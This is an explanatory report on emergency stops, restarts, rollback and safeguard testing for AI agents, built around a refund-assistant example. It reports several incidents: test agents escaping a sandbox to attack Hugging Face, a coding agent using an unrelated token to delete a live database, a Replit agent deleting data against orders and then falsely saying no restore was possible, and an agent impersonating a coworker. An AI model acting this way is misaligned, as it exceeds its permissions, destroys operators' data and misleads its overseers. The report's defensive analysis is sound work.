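An agent may also have delegated tasks to other agents. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Revocation wouldn't affect a sub-agent with a separate password. The same work describes OpenShell, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer. Restarting the sandbox invalidates the old credentials. NVIDIA says its separate Sentry hardware design can quarantine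 an escaping agent within milliseconds, but this claim needs independent testing.

All these methods may fail to stop an agent that leaves the systems its owner controls. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

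Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where someone might have stopped an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means. For informational and economic harms, they usually lacked the legal authority. These figures are only a rough guide because they depend on press reports and the models' reading of them.

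### Actions already under way

A program can report that it has stopped while one of its actions is still running. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this in six widely used software frameworks for building agents. He wrote small programs without a language model and recorded when each action took effect. In all five Python frameworks, an action on a separate worker thread still took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the JavaScript framework, LangGraph.js, this happened even without a separate thread.

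Timeouts had similar problems. CrewAI, for example, reported a timeout only after the late action had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided one form of the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt.

Khan's most serious finding is that pausing one action for human approval doesn't stop other actions in the same step. Suppose the shop's assistant could also order replacements, and in one step it proposes a $90 refund that needs approval and a replacement that doesn't. The framework pauses the refund but sends the replacement. If an employee then discovers that the damage claim is false, the new lamp is already on its way. All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action behaved like this. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. The 363 actions that depended on the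 approval did not run, nor did the 331 scheduled for a later step. A programmer can therefore avoid the problem by placing every consequential action after the approval.

How often this problem occurs depends on the model and the task. On ten tasks that Khan designed to make it possible, GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with another in the same step in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. When Khan connected models to real frameworks, an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In the more natural conversations of τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't occur. Khan notes that the frameworks' documentation implies a complete pause but doesn't formally guarantee one.

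His remedy is an external gate, SoundGate, that every action must pass. It holds actions during a pause and rejects any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked every violation in his tests and added about a millisecond per change, though he designed both the gate and the tests. The shop can get a similar effect by having the payment software check `stopped` immediately before each payment. The payment software then rejects the refund whatever the assistant's framework does after a cancellation.

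Payments that have already reached the payment company may still go through. At 20 refunds a minute, if each payment takes three seconds, about one is under way at any moment, so this adds roughly $100 to the loss. The shop should freeze the queue of waiting refunds without deleting it, because some of those customers have valid claims, and recheck each refund before paying it.

### Choosing a safe state

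The *safe state* is the condition in which the system does least harm while it is stopped. The refund assistant, for example, could pay nothing but still answer questions, record refund requests and tell customers to expect a delay. The web form from the previous section can stay open if the fault is in the model, but it has to stop too if the fault is in the order records, which it also uses to calculate refunds.

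Switching everything off isn't always safe. For the heating controller on a freezing night, the safe state might be a fixed moderate temperature. Process plants need to shut down in a particular sequence. NIST's guide requires that an emergency stop halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards.

A safe state may also be safe for only a limited time. If the shop must pay refunds within 14 days, a stop on day 13 leaves it one day to pay. Someone has to process the urgent cases by hand during the stop.

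### The UK air-traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a safety stop disrupted air travel across the United Kingdom. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the incident. NATS, which runs UK air-traffic control, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight's route and pass it to controllers. That morning, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

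The program looked for an exit point from UK airspace that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that a European system had added later and then reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program detected this impossible sequence and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to the controllers.

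The backup system took over, received the same plan and ran the same software, so it also disconnected itself. Both systems shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan. Staff had to enter flight data by hand, which reduced capacity from about 800 plans an hour to 60. The controllers still had data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as flights changed, and NATS had to restrict departures. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. There were no reports of resulting safety incidents, so the stop did protect the aircraft.

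The disruption came largely from how much the stop shut down and how hard it was to end. The bad plan stayed at the front of the queue because the program had never confirmed processing it. Each time the engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. More than four hours passed before NATS called the manufacturer, whose engineers found the solution within about 30 minutes. They moved the plan to a separate queue that held messages until someone released them.

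NATS argued that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping everything was the safest option. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones. The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the bad plan, for example by quarantining it. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the system should never have passed a plan to the backup after that plan had shut down the main system.

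The shop could combine the two approaches by counting failures. If one order crashes the gate, the program sets that order aside for an employee and continues with the rest. If five different orders crash it within ten minutes, the fault is probably not in the orders, and the program stops all refunds. A second copy of the gate would help if a computer failed, but it would crash on the same orders.

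### Who may restart

A stop should stay on until somebody deliberately resets it, because halting the operation doesn't fix the fault that triggered the stop. Suppose the $5,000 cap reset itself every hour and the fault began at 6 p.m. on a Friday. By 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the assistant could have paid out about $310,000, compared with $5,000 if the stop had stayed on.

Machine safety rules separate resetting an emergency stop from restarting the machine. NIST's guide says that the stop must remain in force until someone specifically overrides it, and that releasing the button must not start the machine. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, an advice page from a maker of safety equipment, adds that nobody may reset the device until the hazard is gone. The reset only prepares the machine to start, and an operator must then start it with a separate control.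 In the shop, clearing `stopped` could likewise leave refunds off until somebody presses a second button.

If many interruptions are brief, requiring a person after every one would be excessive. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes classifying halts by how long a measure of the system's drift, D(t), stays at or above a threshold θ. A halt is *transient* if the drift falls below the threshold within a fixed time, and the system can then recover by itself. Otherwise the halt is *persistent*, and the system is not allowed to clear it. The system is also not allowed to change its own baseline, because it could then end the halt by redefining normal behaviour. For the shop, a short outage at the payment company would be transient, while reaching the spending cap should always require a person.

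More people should be able to stop the assistant than to restart it, because a premature restart lets the losses continue, while an unnecessary stop delays some refunds. Any customer-service employee could have the stop button, but only two or three named people could authorise a restart. Those people need to be reachable and have working logins. During the air-traffic failure, NATS had trouble verifying the on-call engineer's password, and no single person was in charge of the response.

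Before restarting, the responsible person should find and correct what triggered the stop, then run the proposals from the incident through the corrected system without paying them. The system could then run for the first hour with a $500 cap. After the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, access similarly returned in stages, and the public model came back worldwide only after the company had trained a classifier to block the known method of bypassing its safeguards.

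### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate". An automatic spending cap alone wouldn't meet it, because the overseers themselves must be able to intervene.

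This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under these categories.

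Article 14 leaves most of the design choices open. Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

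US rules for securities trading are more specific about limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole
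- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- restrict trading access to people and accounts that the broker has approved
- send reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a fast trading program can't loosen its own limits. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule contains nothing about kill switches or restarting after a stop, but a broker-wide limit works much like the shop's $5,000 cap because it blocks further orders that would exceed the limit. The rule was already in force in 2012, when a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital caused the losses that the next section covers.

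## Rollback after a wrong action

A hard stop prevents further losses but does not undo earlier wrong actions. If the refund assistant paid 50 unjustified refunds of $100 before the $5,000 cap stopped it, the customers have the money, the order records show the refunds, and the shop has sent a confirmation email for each. *Rollback* returns a system to an earlier recorded state. The shop can roll back its order records, but it needs other methods to deal with the money and the emails.

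### Four methods

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's data at one moment. Restoring one takes these steps:

1. The shop copies its data at regular intervals and stores the copies where the assistant can't change them.
2. When somebody discovers the damage, the shop stops all writes.
3. Staff pick the latest copy from before the first wrong write, load it and check it.
4. They re-enter the legitimate changes made since then, as far as they can find them.

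A *recorded inverse* undoes one change and leaves the others in place. Before each change, the program logs the action that would undo it. To undo several changes, the program runs their inverses in reverse order, because a later change may depend on an earlier one.

The inverse has to work on the data as it is when the undo runs. Suppose the assistant reserves $10 on order 7731, which raises the recorded total from $50 to $60. An employee then refunds $20, which raises the total to $80. If the logged inverse is "set the total to 50", running it erases the employee's refund from the record, and the gate could allow another $34 although the customer already has $70. The inverse "subtract 10" leaves the total at $70.

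*Compensation* offsets an action that can't be erased. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 how to organise it for a long series of steps, which they called a *saga*. Each step Tᵢ takes effect immediately and has a compensating action Cᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two sequences happens:

> T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
>
> T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

The second sequence applies when step j + 1 fails. Suppose a customer exchanges a lamp for a cheaper one. T₁ reserves the cheaper lamp, T₂ refunds the $30 difference, and T₃ books a courier. If T₃ fails because no courier serves the address, C₂ charges the customer $30 and C₁ releases the lamp. The shop could avoid C₂, the most awkward step, by booking the courier first and paying the refund last. A compensating action can fail too, so the system has to retry it and eventually call a person.

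The shop can also *hold an effect back* until it is confirmed:

1. The program records the refund as pending and sends nothing.
2. It waits for a confirmation or for a set time.
3. It runs the gate's checks again.
4. It sends the refund once, or drops it if a check fails or an employee has cancelled it.

At 30 refunds an hour, a two-hour wait lets staff cancel about 60 refunds when they discover a fault. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice the delay. Like the edit automata described earlier, the method works only when nobody needs the result at once.

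| What the assistant's software did | How the shop can take it back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved $30 in the order's total | Inverse: subtract 30 | A log entry |
| Changed the order's status | Inverse: restore the old status, if nothing has changed it since | A log entry |
| Queued a refund without sending it | Held back: cancel it | The customer may expect the money |
| Paid out a refund | Compensation: charge the customer | Two transactions, and possibly a dispute |
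| Emailed a confirmation | Held back before sending, otherwise a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| Overwrote many order records | Snapshot | Later changes are lost unless staff re-enter them |

Once a refund has been paid out, the shop can only compensate for it. If a customer has received $110 on order 7731, the shop can ask to charge her the excess $26. It usually needs her permission, and she may refuse, or she may have closed the card. If 60% of the 50 customers with unjustified refunds repay their $100, the shop recovers $3,000 and loses $2,000, plus about four hours of staff time. The compensating charge should also pass through a gate that limits it to the excess and allows it only once, because the same fault could otherwise cause customers to be charged too much.

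### Reversibility as a condition for acting

A gate could use this kind of sorting to block whatever it can't undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested such a gate. A person classifies each tool in advance by whether its action has an exact inverse, has an inverse only under some condition, can be compensated at a loss, uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system. The gate then searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposal and gives each step a score. For a compensable action, the score is

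> φ = w · (1 − w_loss),

where w is the person's confidence in the classification and w_loss is the estimated loss, both on a scale up to 1. Steps that use something up or reach outside the system score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks the proposal if that is below 0.80.

If the shop were fully confident in its classification and set the loss for a refund at 0.3, every refund would score 0.7 and the gate would block them all. The test results show a similar problem. On τ²-bench, the gate raised the average score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area, with the largest gains for weaker models on airline tasks. On the shop tasks, it lowered the score for five of the six models, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues point out that these scores measure whether the agent did the task, not how much harm the gate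 prevented. Still, an assistant whose job is to pay refunds can't avoid actions that are hard to reverse. It makes more sense for the shop to use reversibility to decide how long a refund waits and who checks it.

### What restoring a snapshot discards

Suppose the shop's database receives 20 writes a minute and the shop takes a snapshot every 15 minutes. Just before the next snapshot is due, restoring the last one discards

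> 20 writes per minute × 15 minutes = 300 writes.

If the failure comes at a random moment, restoring the snapshot removes an average of 150 writes, including new orders, address changes and refunds that had nothing to do with the fault. If 300 writes have been made since the snapshot and 6 of them were the assistant's errors, restoring it also removes the 294 legitimate ones.

Restoring a snapshot discards more writes the longer the fault goes unnoticed. After an hour, the latest snapshot without any wrong writes is 60 to 75 minutes old, and restoring it discards up to 1,500 writes. Late discovery seems to be common with agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These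 figures are only suggestive, because most of the agents were answering questions rather than changing a database, and a language model did the annotation. But if a shop keeps only its newest snapshots, all of them may contain wrong writes by the time anyone notices the fault.

More frequent snapshots reduce the loss. With one snapshot a minute, restoring discards at most 20 writes beyond those made since the fault began. Many databases can also log every write and replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as the second before the first wrong write. Staff still have to decide which later writes to keep, and some of these depend on the wrong ones. For example, an employee may have refused a valid claim because the record showed an erroneous refund.

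Restoring the database from a snapshot also removes the records of payments made since the snapshot. Suppose a snapshot from 2:00 shows $50 in refunds on order 7731, the shop pays another $30 at 2:05, and staff restore the snapshot at 2:10. The database shows $50 again, although the customer has received $80. The gate would allow another $34, for a total of $114. The customer's confirmation for the $30, which the payment program had marked as used, would also become valid again. The shop therefore has to compare its records with the payment company's list and add any missing payments before it restarts refunds.

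### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider, until a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it. *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched for another one, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the live database.

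Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway offered narrower tokens, but its interface didn't make clear which one to choose.

The command also took effect at once, because Railway's 48-hour period for cancelling a volume deletion applied only to deletions made through its dashboard, not its API. Railway's staff knew about this limit, which an employee explains to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April.

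The backups didn't help because they were on the same volume. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Futurism reports that PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy.

Early reports called part of the loss permanent, including Techzine's, which said that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. But on 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery but didn't say how much data came back, so the claim that it was complete rests mainly on Railway's word.

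Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which helps explain the early reports. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS therefore depended on a copy that it couldn't restore on its own. The refund shop should keep its own copy in a separate account, with credentials that no agent can reach, and practise restoring from it.

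Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its API and to deletions of backups. This protects customers from a mistaken command, whether a person or a program sends it, as long as somebody notices before the delay ends.

### Replit and the model's account of a failure

An earlier deletion shows why people shouldn't ask the model whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which hosts software projects. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that a restore was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and posted at the time that it had worked.

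The agent's claim about the restore was generated text, and nothing required the model to check it. When questioned after the deletion, Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Many headlines featured this confession, but an explanation generated afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. During an incident, the shop's staff need a written procedure that lists where the copies are and how to load them.

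### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Software for building agents often lets an operator return an agent to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its conversation and other working state. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo changes the agent made to outside systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get information from a coworker named Alex Turner. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to its first step would remove the mistake from its conversation, but the account would still have the wrong name.

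If a rollback restores the agent's state but not the bank's, the agent can pay twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores the agent to the checkpoint before the payment. The agent sends the payment again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new transaction, and Bob gets $1,000 in total. If Bob runs the confirmation service, he can cause the crash deliberately and repeatedly.

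When conventional software retries a bank request, it sends the identical request again, so the bank recognises the reference number and ignores the duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change its text even with the randomness setting at zero.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, and the bank recognised duplicates only by reference number. The result shows that restoring can reliably cause duplicate payments under these conditions, but not how often this happens in practice.

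They also reviewed 12 frameworks and products for agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK. None of them enforced *exactly-once* effects, meaning that each intended action happens once however often the software retries it. Users had reported that CrewAI sent emails again and that charges were repeated after retries in the automation tool n8n. Google warns in its documentation that rewinding an agent can't undo effects outside it. Much of this evidence consists of bug reports, which can't show which framework is worst, and some of the reported repeats happened without a restore.

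Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let someone reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a server with a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. The refund assistant's confirmations are safe from this as long as the shop's database stores the "used" mark and nobody restores that database to an earlier state.

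### A key that survives the restore

The shop can prevent duplicate payments with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that it sends with each payment request. The payment company carries out the first request with a given key and returns the stored result for any repeat. But as Wang and colleagues note, a key derived from the original request may not match when a model rewrites the request. If the program builds the key from the model's explanation, "lamp arrived damaged" and "damaged lamp" produce different keys, so the payment company carries out both requests.

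The key should therefore come from identifiers that the model doesn't write, such as the order number in the shop's records and the number of the customer's case:

```python
def pay_once(order_id, case_id, amount, db):
    key = f"refund:{order_id}:{case_id}"
    record = db.get_or_create(key, amount=amount)   # one indivisible step
    if record.amount != amount:
        return "reject: this case already has a refund"
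    if record.result is None:
        record.result = payments.refund(order_id, amount,

idempotency_key=key)
        db.save(record)
    return record.result
```

The key leaves out the amount because a restored assistant might propose $31 instead of $30, which would create a new key and a second payment. With the amount left out, the function rejects the $31 because the case already has a refund. If the program crashes after the payment but before saving the result, the retry sends the same key, and the payment company returns the first result. Some payment companies delete old keys, and Stripe can delete them after 24 hours. If a record has had no result for that long, the program should look up the payment before sending anything.

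The shop's website has to create the case number when the customer reports a problem. If the assistant could open cases, it might open a second one for the same lamp after being restored to an earlier state, and get a new key. Two damaged items on one order need two cases, because each case allows only one refund.

The $84 limit on order 7731 can't replace the key. With $50 already refunded, a $10 refund could go out three times and bring the total to only $80, so the gate would allow all three.

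Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which they haven't yet built. The system would log every irreversible tool call, and after a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new call meant the same as a logged one, the system would return the old result instead of repeating the action. Otherwise, it would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch. This could cover tools that have no natural key, but the comparison would be a learned guardrail and could mistake a duplicate for a new request.

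### Agents that go back to a checkpoint

Restoring works much better when the agent's actions affect only files that the system controls. AgentRewind, a system that Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built for long engineering tasks, lets an agent decide for itself to go back. It works as follows:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the agent's context (its instructions and the conversation so far) and sₜ is the state of the files in its working folder.
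2. When the agent finds that it can't make progress, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list with a summary of each step.
3. It writes a note about what it learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The system restores the context and the files together and adds the note to the context.
5. The agent continues from there. The system takes earlier tool results from its log and doesn't run those tools again.

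In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately broken. Both with and without AgentRewind, the agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. Without AgentRewind, it later created new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to the point just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs to the library, and used the correct setting.

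The team tested the system with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, its own set of 82 tasks, and then removed one part at a time:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state, no rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the notes | 51.2% |

An agent that restored its context but not its files did worse than one that never rolled back. Its restored context no longer matched the files. A refund assistant has the same problem after a restore, because its conversation no longer includes the payment but the money has already been sent.

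The gain of almost 26 percentage points probably overstates what users would see elsewhere. After each attempt, the benchmark gave the agent feedback identifying the first requirement it had failed, and few real tasks provide such reliable feedback. The tasks also involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favours a system that can. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a fairer test of recovery, with both methods starting from the same 50 failed states, AgentRewind recovered from 30% of them, compared with 8% for an agent that simply continued.

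Zhuang and colleagues state that the system can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as network requests or calls to other services.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model reviews the agent's progress at intervals, so recovery doesn't depend only on the agent noticing its own failure. The system tries to restore the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, because going back further would discard useful work. It keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but tries to exclude claims about the current state, which the restore has made false. Average success on three benchmarks rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

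Payments need a different rule about what to remember, because "The customer has received $30" is a claim about the current state that remains true after a restore. After each restore, the shop's program should therefore give the assistant a fresh list of the order's payments from the payment records.

Even when the system controls everything involved, restoring an earlier state often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. None of the responses to a detected problem removed its effects. Researchers have also paid more attention to what agents store than to how they recover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls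 rollback "the rarest capability".

### Checking the result before keeping it

A system can decide whether to keep a group of actions by measuring what they did. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues developed to repair faults in cloud services, works this way. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system saves a checkpoint, carries out a limited group of actions, and records each one on an *undo stack*, a list that it reverses from the most recent entry back. It then compares a measure of how severe the fault is with the value from before, and keeps the changes only if

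> severity after ≤ severity before.

In STRATUS, a separate undo agent reverses actions that turn out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud faults.

The test can miss harm that the severity measure leaves out. If the refund shop measured severity only by the number of open complaints, an assistant that paid everyone would pass, because the complaints would disappear. The measure would also have to include the money paid out. The stack contains only actions that the system can reverse, so it would cover changes to the shop's settings or order records but not refunds that customers have received.

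### When going back made things worse

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital increased its losses by reverting its software during a failure. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code for handling certain customer orders on seven of its eight servers. A technician had failed to copy it to the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new code reused a marker in the orders that had once switched Power Peg on.

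On 1 August, orders with this marker began to arrive. The seven servers processed them correctly, but on the eighth server they activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored the old code, and because incoming orders still carried the marker, Power Peg started on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It couldn't take back completed trades, and it lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have reduced the loss.

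The old software had been harmless only as long as no orders with the marker arrived. Knight went back to the old code without stopping those orders, a combination it hadn't run before the failure. By contrast, when Cloudflare restored its earlier feature file in November 2025, its machines had been running on a good file with the same traffic shortly before.

The shop could repeat Knight's mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a new version of its payment program stores pending refunds in cents, while the old one reads them as dollars. If the shop reverts only the program, a pending refund of 90 cents becomes a refund of $90, which the $100 limit would not block. Before reverting, the shop should freeze the queue and run the old version on the waiting refunds without paying them. It can then compare each amount with the one the customer confirmed.

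## Testing the checks for misses and false blocks

Running a program on real refunds without paying them, as the shop should do before it reverts to old software, is also the main way to test a gate. The gate can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is a violating proposal that it allows, and a *false block* is an acceptable proposal that it rejects. Engineers measure them as follows:

- The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by all violating proposals.
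- The *false-block rate* is the number of false blocks divided by all acceptable proposals.
- *Precision* is the number of correct blocks divided by all blocks.

Suppose the refund assistant makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 violate the shop's rules. The gate catches 90 of these and wrongly blocks 99 (1%) of the other 9,900.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates a rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
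| Acceptable | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 10% and the false-block rate is 1%, but precision is only 48%, because just 90 of the 189 blocked refunds are violations. The other 99 are valid. Even a 1% false-block rate produces that many because acceptable proposals are so much more common than violations. At five minutes per case, staff need almost 16 hours to check all 189.

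The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. This gate decides 9,891 of the 10,000 cases correctly, while a gate that allows everything decides 9,900 correctly.

If v is the share of proposals that violate a rule, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

> precision = v(1 − m) / [v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f].

If a better model halves the violations to 0.5%, precision falls to 31%, even though the gate hasn't changed. In the original example, cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 90%. The shop should also calculate these figures for each rule, because a good average can hide a bad rule like the airline's baggage gate, which was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections.

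People have to decide which proposals are violations by applying the written policy, because a gate judged by its own code never misses one.

### Replaying recorded proposals

The shop can test its safeguards in five steps:

1. Replay recorded proposals through the new rules.
2. Seed known violations of each type.
3. Run the new rules on live proposals without letting them block anything.
4. Audit a sample of both blocked and allowed actions.
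5. Practise the hard stop and a full restore.

Replaying past calls is a good way to test a deterministic check because the same input always produces the same verdict. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) ran a deterministic check on 2,975 tool calls, once after the fact and once as if each call were about to happen, and got identical verdicts.

A replay works only if the shop saved the facts that the gate read at the time. A $30 refund on order 7731 is valid when earlier refunds come to $50. Once the shop has paid it, the records show $80, and the gate would reject the same refund in a replay against those records.

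Replay also lets the shop compare versions of a gate on identical proposals, so the model's random choices don't cause differences in the results. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng and colleagues ran 3,456 stored proposals from three small models through each of their database checks.

But a recording can't show what the model would have done after a block. In another of their experiments, the check blocked four small models in 1,839 cases where no retry was safe. When the models received only a notice that a record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy, they attempted the write again 48.2% of the time. When they received the failed condition and the current value, they did so 1.6% of the time. The shop therefore also needs some tests with whole conversations.

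### Seeding violations

Past proposals may contain few violations, and the staff may not know which ones they are. The shop can write its own violating proposals, covering every harm on its list, and run them through a copy of the gate that can't pay anyone. It also needs acceptable proposals close to the limits. On order 7731, with $50 already refunded, a further refund of $34 should pass and one of $34.01 should fail.

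*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mix to test rules for coding agents. For each of 38 rules, a model wrote five sessions. In two, the agent obeyed the rule but came close to breaking it or did something that resembled a violation. In the other three, it broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless.

Suppose the shop seeds 300 independent violations and the gate catches them all. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be

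> (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the checks missed 1% of violations, they would catch all 300 seeded violations with a probability of only 4.9%. The shop can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1% for violations like those it seeded. With no misses, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single miss in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

If none of the 300 violations involved a voucher, the test gives no evidence about vouchers. The violations also have to differ in ways that could affect the verdict. Three hundred refunds of $840 on different orders amount to little more than one test, because a gate that rejects the first will almost certainly reject the rest. If the shop seeds 50 violations of each of six types, the bound on the miss rate for any one type is looser, at about 6%.

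The shop can check its tests by removing one condition from the gate at a time. When Zheng and colleagues removed the permission condition from their rule-based check, it let through every write whose permission had just been withdrawn. Removing the data integrity condition changed nothing, because another condition blocked the same writes. If the shop deletes a rule and all its tests still pass, either another rule catches the same cases or no test exercises the deleted one.

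### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, or shadow mode, a new rule records whether it would block each live proposal but doesn't block any. Existing rules still apply.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check that looks for suspicious repetition, among other things, in a live agent's output. On its first run, it flagged star ratings shared by about ten legitimate sources. Earlier offline tests, which included only four clean cases, hadn't revealed the problem. The team fixed the rule the same day, and the check then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence that false alarms had become rare, but it provides no evidence about misses, because the check didn't catch anything in that time either.

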